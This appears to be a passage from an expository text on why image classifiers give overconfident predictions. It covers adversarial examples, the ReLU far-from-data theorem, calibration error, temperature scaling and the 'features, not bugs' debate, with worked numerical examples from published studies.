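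Goodfellow and colleagues have three pieces of evidence. First, plain linear models are just as easy to fool. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Second, a single gradient step, which would be the best possible attack on a linear model, also works well on deep networks. Third, a deep network and a linear model often make the same mistakes. When a deep maxout network and softmax regression both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases. Deep networks therefore seem to share much of their behaviour with a linear model trained on the same data, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that this does not explain all the errors.

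Linearity also helps explain why networks give confident answers to noise. Multiplying every pixel of an input by ten makes a linear model's logits, and the gaps between them, ten times larger, apart from any constant terms. An input with large values is therefore enough to get a confident answer from such a model.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of deep networks gives high-confidence predictions on inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero. The theorem covers networks that combine weighted sums with ReLUs and certain other simple operations.

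Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit for class $k$. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line from the origin. For almost every $x$,

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Each ReLU is either passing its value on or giving zero. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is just a weighted sum plus a constant for each class. The network therefore divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear formula. There are finitely many regions, because a finite number of ReLUs can combine in only finitely many ways.
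2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can never re-enter it. A line running outwards forever can cross only finitely many regions, and after some point it must stay in one that extends to infinity.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k^\top x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls away from the others at a constant rate. Its lead grows without limit, so its softmax value approaches 1.

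The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights $v_k$ within a region, since the gap between their logits would then stay constant. The words "almost every" exclude the rare directions in which two classes tie.

A network with one input and two classes shows how this works. Let the logit for class A be $\max(0,x)$ and the logit for class B be $3\max(0,x-2)$, and suppose all the training examples lie between 0 and 4. The network is linear in each of three regions, with borders at 0 and 2. Class A has the higher logit between 0 and 3. Beyond 3, class B leads by $2x-6$. At $x=4$, the edge of the data, the lead is 2 and the confidence is 88%. The confidence rises to 99.75% at $x=6$ and above 99.9999% at $x=10$, although there were no training examples near there. To the left of 0, both logits are zero and the confidence stays at 50%. This is the exception to the theorem, because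 both classes have the same weights there. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have such regions in every direction.

Dividing all the logits by a constant cannot solve the problem, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit as the input moves further out. The network reaches the same confidence, but at a greater distance. The theorem holds for any training data, as long as the weights meet its condition.

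However, the theorem gives no distance at which confidence must be high, and an image cannot move outwards forever because its pixel values lie between 0 and 1. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which considers how networks extrapolate, warns that people often overstate such results and that the theorem is about ReLU networks. It does not cover the vision transformer that was so easy to fool with static and dots, because that network multiplies parts of its input together and so is not built from linear pieces. The transformer's confident errors must come from behaviour that is only approximately linear, or from something else.

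Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs had pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so the researchers also clipped every value to that range. Even then, the networks were more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the MNIST inputs and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 inputs. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly 90% of the pixel values to the maximum, leaving almost white images with scattered darker or coloured dots. These are still valid images, so the limited range of pixel values gives little protection against overconfidence in practice.

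Other kinds of input have no such range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that predict a patient's condition from brain scans and elapsed time, which has no upper limit. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observations supplied to the model.

### Networks whose confidence fades with distance

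A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored examples instead of taking weighted sums of pixels. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

where the $x_l$ are the training examples, the $\alpha_{kl}$ are learned weights and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the response fades. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so all the logits are too. With $K$ classes, softmax then gives each class a probability close to $1/K$.

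Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. ReLU networks have no comparable guarantee.

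Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues are consistent with this. Their RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits at $\epsilon = 0.25$, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A softmax over ten digits always gives its top class at least 10%, so this network's outputs evidently did not have to add up to one. The network was still easy to mislead, but one could have used its low confidence to discard the mistakes.

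The RBF network was also much less confident when confidence was warranted, averaging 60.6% on unaltered digits, because an RBF unit responds only near one point. Shifting a digit by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values and may move it far from the stored example, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues say that RBF networks therefore cannot generalise very well. They tried to build deeper networks with similar properties, but every version that resisted the attacks had a high error rate on its training data. A linear unit, by contrast, responds to everything in a certain direction, including new examples of the class and many unrelated inputs.

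### Limiting confidence with uncertain weights

Another approach is to keep the ReLU layers and change only how the network turns their output into a probability. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) does this for two-class networks. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value. The paper's method replaces the last layer's weights with a bell-shaped distribution around their trained values and averages the predictions over it.

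Let $\phi$ be the list of numbers that the last layer receives, $\mu$ the trained weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the weights are. The usual score $\mu^\top\phi$ becomes approximately

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

Far from the data, the numerator still grows in proportion to the distance, but the denominator now grows at the same rate, so the score levels off.

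With a single feature, a trained weight of 2 and a variance of 1, the ordinary network is 88% confident at $\phi = 1$ and practically certain at $\phi = 10$. The averaged version is 84% and 96% confident at the same two inputs. Its confidence never goes above about 96%, but that is still very high for an input unlike anything in the training data. Raising the variance to 16 lowers the limit to 69%, but it also lowers the confidence at $\phi = 1$, where the data might be, to 68%. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

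The method in *Being Bayesian* can be added to an existing network without retraining, and it leaves the boundary between the two classes unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. The proofs cover only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues also report good results with more. The method limits confidence far from the training data but doesn't bring it down to 50%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) was a further attempt to correct the remaining overconfidence.

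Another approach also uses a density, but fits it to a network's features instead of to the pixels. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which concerns predictions about single cells, gives a theorem for ReLU networks that as an input moves outwards in almost any direction, its features eventually move away along a straight line and the density fitted to them falls to zero. The model treats a prediction as poorly supported when this density is low. The theorem uses the same geometry as that of Hein and colleagues and has the same limit, since it guarantees nothing about an unfamiliar image at an ordinary distance.

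### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues propose training image networks to have low confidence on noise. In each training step, half the examples are ordinary labelled images and half are noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, and then blurring the result. For each noise image, training adds a penalty that increases with the network's highest confidence, so the penalty is lowest when all classes get the same probability.

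A stricter version, called ACET, does not use the noise images as they are. For each noise image $Z$, it searches nearby for the image $u$ that makes the network most confident, and applies the penalty there:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual penalty on labelled examples, $p_k$ is the softmax value for class $k$, and $\lambda$ weights the noise term. The search may change each pixel value by up to 0.3.

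The table shows the average confidence that Hein and colleagues report for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Noise with search (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other object photographs (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
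| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

ACET achieved this gain without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, where its error rate was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training.

Training on plain noise lowered the network's confidence on plain noise, but the researchers could still find nearby inputs that raised it. ACET kept confidence low even under that search. It also made the network less confident about adversarial examples, although its training had included none. But it did not lower confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects or classrooms, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

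The MNIST results follow the same pattern. The *Supplement to "Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data"* describes an ordinary digit network that was 99.60% confident that a greyscale photograph was a 2. The ACET network's highest confidence on any such photograph was 40.41%. On handwritten letters, ACET reduced average confidence only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of that confidence is reasonable, since an "o" can look exactly like a 0.

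The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because the network still consists of ReLUs. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. When the researchers clipped the scaled values to the valid range, the share of inputs with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On SVHN, the share was still 50.2%.

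Later work suggests that ACET's benefit for foreign images depends on the details. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained their own ACET network on CIFAR-10. Average confidence on house numbers was 84.22% with ordinary training and 82.16% with ACET, whereas Hein and colleagues had found a drop from 80.0% to 26.3%. On altered noise, however, ACET again lowered confidence to the minimum of 10%.

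Tang and colleagues replace the noise with ambiguous pictures. Their program compresses each training image into a short list of numbers and looks for pairs of neighbouring images whose lists point in very different directions. It then mixes the two lists and turns the result back into a picture. They train the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for these pictures. This lowered average confidence to 13.18% on house numbers, and from 85.98% to 64.79% on CIFAR-100 photographs.

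In the paper's own results, the method raised the error rate from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.03% to 27.73% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, although the paper claims that it does not sacrifice accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network's confidence on house numbers fell from 48.27% after ordinary training to 9.30%, but its confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 56.34% to 61.88%. As with ACET, the method worked least well on foreign images that resembled the training photographs.

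## Are networks overconfident on ordinary data?

Someone who uses a photograph classifier may show it only ordinary photographs, never static or altered images. We can use the test set to check whether its confidence on ordinary photographs is justified. Image networks of the mid-2010s were often overconfident even on these. Newer ones are often better calibrated, and some are underconfident.

### Measuring calibration error

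To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a network's answers into $M$ bins by confidence. They then compare the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number and $n$ is the number of answers overall.

Suppose a network gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 65% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 10%. The network's overall accuracy is 70% and its mean confidence is 80%, so the difference between them is also 10 points. The two results match only because the network is overconfident in both bins. If 80 of the answers at 65%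 confidence had been right, accuracy and mean confidence would both be 80%, but the ECE would be 15%.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an ECE of 10% could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. Opposite errors can cancel out only within the same bin. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1 might hold 100 answers at a confidence of 0.91, all of them right, and 100 at 0.99, of which 90 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence is nine points too low for the first group and nine points too high for the second.

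Splitting the bin at 0.95 would expose both errors. But narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated network gives five answers at a confidence of 0.8, it will often get three or five right instead of four, and the measured gap will average 0.13. With 100 answers, it will average about 0.03. The ECE therefore tends to be too low with wide bins and too high with sparsely filled ones.

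In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose estimating calibration error without bins. They train a second model to correct the classifier's probabilities and measure how much the correction helps on examples the second model has not seen. On average, this estimate cannot exceed the true calibration error, and it can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The measurements below all use the older method with bins.

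### The networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a lower error rate (27.83%, compared with 44.92%) but a higher ECE (16.53%, compared with 4.85%). Its accuracy was about 72%, and if it was overconfident in nearly every bin, its average confidence was about 89%.

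The contrast was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% and the LeNet 3.02%. Two large ImageNet networks had ECEs of 5.48% and 6.28%. Most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had ECEs between 4% and 10%, so the CIFAR-100 example is extreme. Because ECE is an average, it can be modest even when some bins have large errors. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet's worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 33.78 points, although that bin may contain few images.

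Guo and colleagues then varied the networks' design and training to see what affected calibration:

- **Depth and width.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and separately added filters to a ResNet with 14 layers. Larger networks tended to make fewer errors on CIFAR-100, but their ECE rose substantially. Even the smallest were somewhat miscalibrated.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network, which makes deep networks easier to train. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates.
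- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. As the researchers strengthened it, the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet kept improving well past the point of best accuracy.

Designers had increasingly been making choices linked to worse calibration in these results. Networks were getting deeper, batch normalisation had become common, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that these choices caused the miscalibration.

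### Why training raises confidence

Training minimises a penalty, called the loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit leads by a margin $m$, the loss on that example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88% and a loss of 0.127, while a margin of 4 gives 98% and 0.018. Doubling all the logits raises the margin from 2 to 4, which removes most of the loss without changing any prediction.

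Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower its training loss by scaling up its logits, which only requires larger weights in the last layer. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove for any number of classes that the loss keeps falling as the logits grow if every example is classified correctly, but is lowest at a finite scale if even one is wrong. They state this for held-out examples, but the mathematics is the same for a training set. The result may also explain why weight decay helps, since weight decay penalises large weights.

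The network misclassifies some test images, and the loss on a mistake grows with confidence, from 2.127 at a margin of 2 to 4.018 at a margin of 4. Suppose a two-class network gets every training image right and 88% of the test images right, always with a margin of 2. It is 88% confident, so it is calibrated on the test images, where its average loss is 0.37. If further training doubles its logits, the training loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, but the test loss rises to 0.50 because the network is now 98% confident and still right only 88% of the time.

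Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and reduced the size of the training steps after 250 passes through the data. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The loss then rose, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. A network can therefore overfit in its probabilities, becoming more overconfident on test images, while it classifies more of those images correctly.

The margins can become very large. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) report in *ADS-C* that a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a median margin of 14.4 over the runner-up and a median confidence above 99.999%. Most of those answers may well be right, so these figures alone aren't evidence of overconfidence.

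However, adding parameters does not always make calibration worse. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a simplified two-class model exactly. When they tuned the penalty on its weights for each model size, calibration neither steadily improved nor steadily worsened as the model grew.

### Temperature scaling

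If all the logits are too large by about the same factor, dividing them by one number should correct the confidence. This method is called temperature scaling, and the number is the temperature $T$:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers leave the trained network as it is and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a validation set. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Changing the temperature doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

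Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that replaces each logit with a weighted mixture of all the logits. For 100 classes, it has 10,100 numbers to fit, and the validation set had only 5,000 images. It raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.49% and its error rate from 27.83% to 38.77%. Another correction could scale each class separately, but the fitted factors were nearly the same for every class, which supports the idea that the networks' logits were too large overall.

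Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes a classifier's answers. They also warn that a network may happen to get every example in a small validation set right, in which case the best temperature is zero, which would make the network completely certain of everything. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling can itself cause miscalibration when the validation set doesn't resemble the data the network later receives. No fixed temperature can prevent a ReLU network from becoming confident far from its training data.

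### Did the trend continue?

Guo and colleagues had described networks becoming more accurate but worse calibrated. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that this trend had not continued. Several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the small sliding filters of AlexNet and ResNet, were among the best.

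Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. One vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. But neither size nor the amount of pretraining data explained the differences between families. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of about 1.8% whether it had been pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they did not isolate its effect.

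They also asked how much such differences matter to a user who can refer doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. In their calculations, the larger of the two transformers was cheaper at every cost and referral rate they tried, because its extra accuracy outweighed its slightly worse calibration.

Differences of one percentage point are hard to measure with bins. Minderer and colleagues divided 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. In a bin where a perfectly calibrated network is right 80% of the time, chance alone produces an average gap of 1.6 points between confidence and accuracy, about as large as the total ECE of the better models. Most of these models' answers probably fall into bins with higher accuracy, where chance produces smaller gaps.

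In one family of ResNets, the more accurate models appeared better calibrated with one number of bins and worse calibrated with another. This happened because random variation adds most to the gap in bins where accuracy is close to 50%, so it inflates the ECE of weaker models more. Minderer and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons with two measures that need no bins: the loss and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. The relationships between the families stayed largely the same, so the main finding doesn't depend on the binning.

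### Networks that are too cautious

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%. If nearly all of that error came from underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%.

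An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%, so it looked much better calibrated than ConvNeXt. Temperature scaling reversed the order, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the transformer's to 2.1%. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore came from the scale of its logits, as it had for the ResNets of 2017, but ConvNeXt was underconfident rather than overconfident.

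Hekler and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they mention the architecture, the amount and variety of training data, and the use of altered images and other training techniques as possibilities. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%, can produce underconfidence. With two classes and a target of 95%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94 and rises beyond it, so training no longer favours ever larger logits. If the network is then right more than 95% of the time, it will be underconfident. Minderer and colleagues had also found one strongly underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only one in their study trained with label smoothing.

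Deep networks can therefore be overconfident or underconfident on ordinary images, depending on how developers train them. The size of the error also varies with training, and a single temperature often removes most of it.

ImageNet results don't necessarily carry over to other kinds of images, though. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On these images, ConvNeXt and ResNet were consistently better calibrated than the two transformers. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as it had on ImageNet, but it helped less on the other three.

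### When the pictures change

A temperature chosen on clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence. *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared calibration methods under distribution shift. According to Minderer and colleagues, accuracy and calibration in that study both got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution. Methods that improved calibration on ordinary test data did not necessarily improve it on shifted data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that temperature scaling often failed in the 2019 tests, even under moderate shift.

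Minderer and colleagues saw the same decline on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with blur, pixelation, compression damage and similar faults added at five levels of severity. The decline was slower for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. In most families, calibration also declined less in larger models, although they were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs. The models that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures were also among the best calibrated on several other collections, including drawings and sculptures of the same kinds of objects. Calibration on the test set is therefore somewhat useful for choosing between architectures, although it is a poor guide to which correction method will still work when the data shift.

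The newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested behaved differently on ImageNet-C, where their ECE fell as the damage increased. Much of this improvement can arise without robustness, when underconfidence on clean images offsets a failure to lower confidence enough on damaged ones. Suppose a network is 77% confident and 86% accurate on clean photographs. If damage lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 74%, its ECE may improve from nine points to one, even though confidence has fallen much less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues had already explained the results for their underconfident family of models this way, and argued that such a model is not better calibrated in general.

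The results for EVA after temperature scaling are consistent with this explanation. A temperature chosen on clean photographs removed EVA's initial underconfidence but raised its ECE on badly damaged photographs, by 1.8 points at the fourth level of severity and 3.4 at the fifth. The newer models also seem to show some real improvement. Their confidence rose less relative to accuracy as the damage increased, and even after correction, their ECE under severe shift stayed below that of the older models.

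Results on satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On two colour-image datasets, the average ECE was 2.3% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 2.4% for general-purpose ones. Simulated cloud at the third level of severity raised it to 44% for the first group and 25% for the second. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy across the study fell to 15%, and the models were still overconfident. Heavy cloud may hide much of the scene, which would explain the low accuracy, but a well-calibrated model would also have low confidence.

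Another remedy is to train several networks separately and average their probabilities. Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Suppose two networks give "lion" a probability of 95%, while a third ranks "library" first and gives "lion" 3%. The average for "lion" is about 64%, so the ensemble is less confident than the first two networks. If all three confidently make the same mistake, averaging neither corrects it nor lowers the confidence.

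In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, neither ensembles nor temperature scaling could make up for the damage to calibration. But the researchers kept the encoders fixed throughout. If the members of an ensemble shared an encoder, they were less able to disagree than fully separate networks, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

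## Does being fooled show that a network has not generalised?

Changing the temperature can often correct a network's confidence on ordinary data without changing its accuracy. But Nguyen and colleagues took fooling images as a reason to question how well deep networks generalise, and changing the temperature could not fix poor generalisation. Goodfellow and colleagues went further, arguing that classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples are not learning "the true underlying concepts" and amount to a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it.

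Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The network gives confident wrong answers to pictures that would not mislead a person.
2. A network that had learned the same concepts as people would not do this.
3. So the network has learned something else.
4. A network that has learned something else will do worse on new pictures than its test score suggests.

The experiments show that the network can be fooled, and it is reasonable to conclude that it has learned something other than the human concepts. But this is weak evidence that its test score is misleading, because a rule can differ from the human concept and still give the right answer for nearly every picture that comes up. Goodfellow and colleagues accept this in the same passage, saying that the "Potemkin village" works well on naturally occurring data and fails at points with low probability.

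### What an average leaves out

Test accuracy estimates an average over the distribution the pictures come from, so each kind of picture counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a network is right on 98% of ordinary photographs and wrong on every contrived picture. If one picture in a million is contrived, its accuracy over the whole distribution is 0.98 × 0.999999, or 97.9999%, and a test set of 10,000 pictures would almost certainly contain no contrived ones. Accuracy drops noticeably only if someone supplies such pictures on purpose. If one in ten were contrived, it would be 88.2%.

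The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 0.94% of ordinary MNIST digits and 89.4% of altered ones. If one digit in every thousand were altered this way, the network's overall error rate would rise only to 1.03%.

A network can be very accurate even though almost every picture has a misclassified neighbour, because these neighbours take up little of the space around the picture. Szegedy and colleagues found that random changes as large as those that fool the network rarely cause errors, so a camera is unlikely to produce a misclassified neighbour by accident. Accuracy isn't defined for images of static, because none of the available labels is correct.

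Nguyen and colleagues found that their digit network was far more accurate than their ImageNet network but much easier to fool with static. If being easy to fool were a sign of poor generalisation, we would expect the less accurate network to be easier to fool. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the results don't suggest that a good test score protects a network from being fooled.

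Adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool, improved accuracy on ordinary digits only a little. It lowered the maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, and that of a larger version from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. If being fooled showed that a network had not generalised, we would also expect a much larger improvement. But the networks already classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly while they were still easy to fool.

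### Altered cues that generalise

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make a stronger case against the inference in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks can be fooled because they use cues that generalise but that people don't notice.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

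$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

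A simple example shows how such features can support an accurate classifier. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel value is 0.02 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A person would see only noise. But the pixel values add up to +200 or −200 on average, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the total therefore gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and no other rule can do better on these data. An attacker can still reduce the accuracy to 2.3% by shifting every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction, which is tiny compared with the noise. Being easy to fool therefore does not show that this classifier generalises poorly.

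To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They picked a target class for each training picture and altered the picture slightly so that the classifier would assign it to that class.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the label simply looked wrong, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat.
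4. They trained a new network on these altered pictures and no others.
5. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their true labels.

In one version, they chose the target classes at random. In the other, the target depended on the original class, so every cat might become a "dog". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
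|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest figures are the most informative, because they come from the version in which the visible shapes went with the wrong labels. A network that had learned from the shapes alone would label real cats as dogs and get nearly everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must have come largely from the small alterations, so the cues the attack inserted also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

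Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust cues. They used a network that adversarial training had made harder to fool. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the original. The adjusted picture then shared the cues that the robust network used in the original, but its other contents were unrelated to the label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy and was fairly hard to fool. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

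Shared cues would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. The researchers trained five network designs on the altered, relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were the ones the original attack fooled most often.

### Features, bugs or both?

The journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both repeated the relabelling experiment successfully. No attempt to replicate the results failed.

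Goh looked for another explanation. With random targets, an alteration could add a trace of the target class's visible features, and the new network could learn from that trace. He found that this accounted for a little of the accuracy with random targets, but found no evidence of it when the original class determined the target.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable cue. He altered CIFAR-10 pictures to push one network towards a wrong class and ten other networks towards the true class. These pictures fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack of the same size fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. He then used his pictures in the relabelling experiment. A new network trained on pictures from the standard attack classified 23.7%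 of ordinary test pictures correctly. A network trained on his pictures classified only 2.5% correctly, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also found a case in which overfitting does cause the vulnerability. The task was to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

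Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and their paper does include this caveat in a footnote. Their answer seems fair, because the relabelling result needs only some of the altered cues to generalise, and nobody in the exchange disputed that. But Nakkiran's example means that we can't assume a fooled network was using useful features. It may be easy to fool because it uses subtle cues that really do predict the label, or because it has fitted errors in its training labels, and we can't tell which from the fact that it was fooled.

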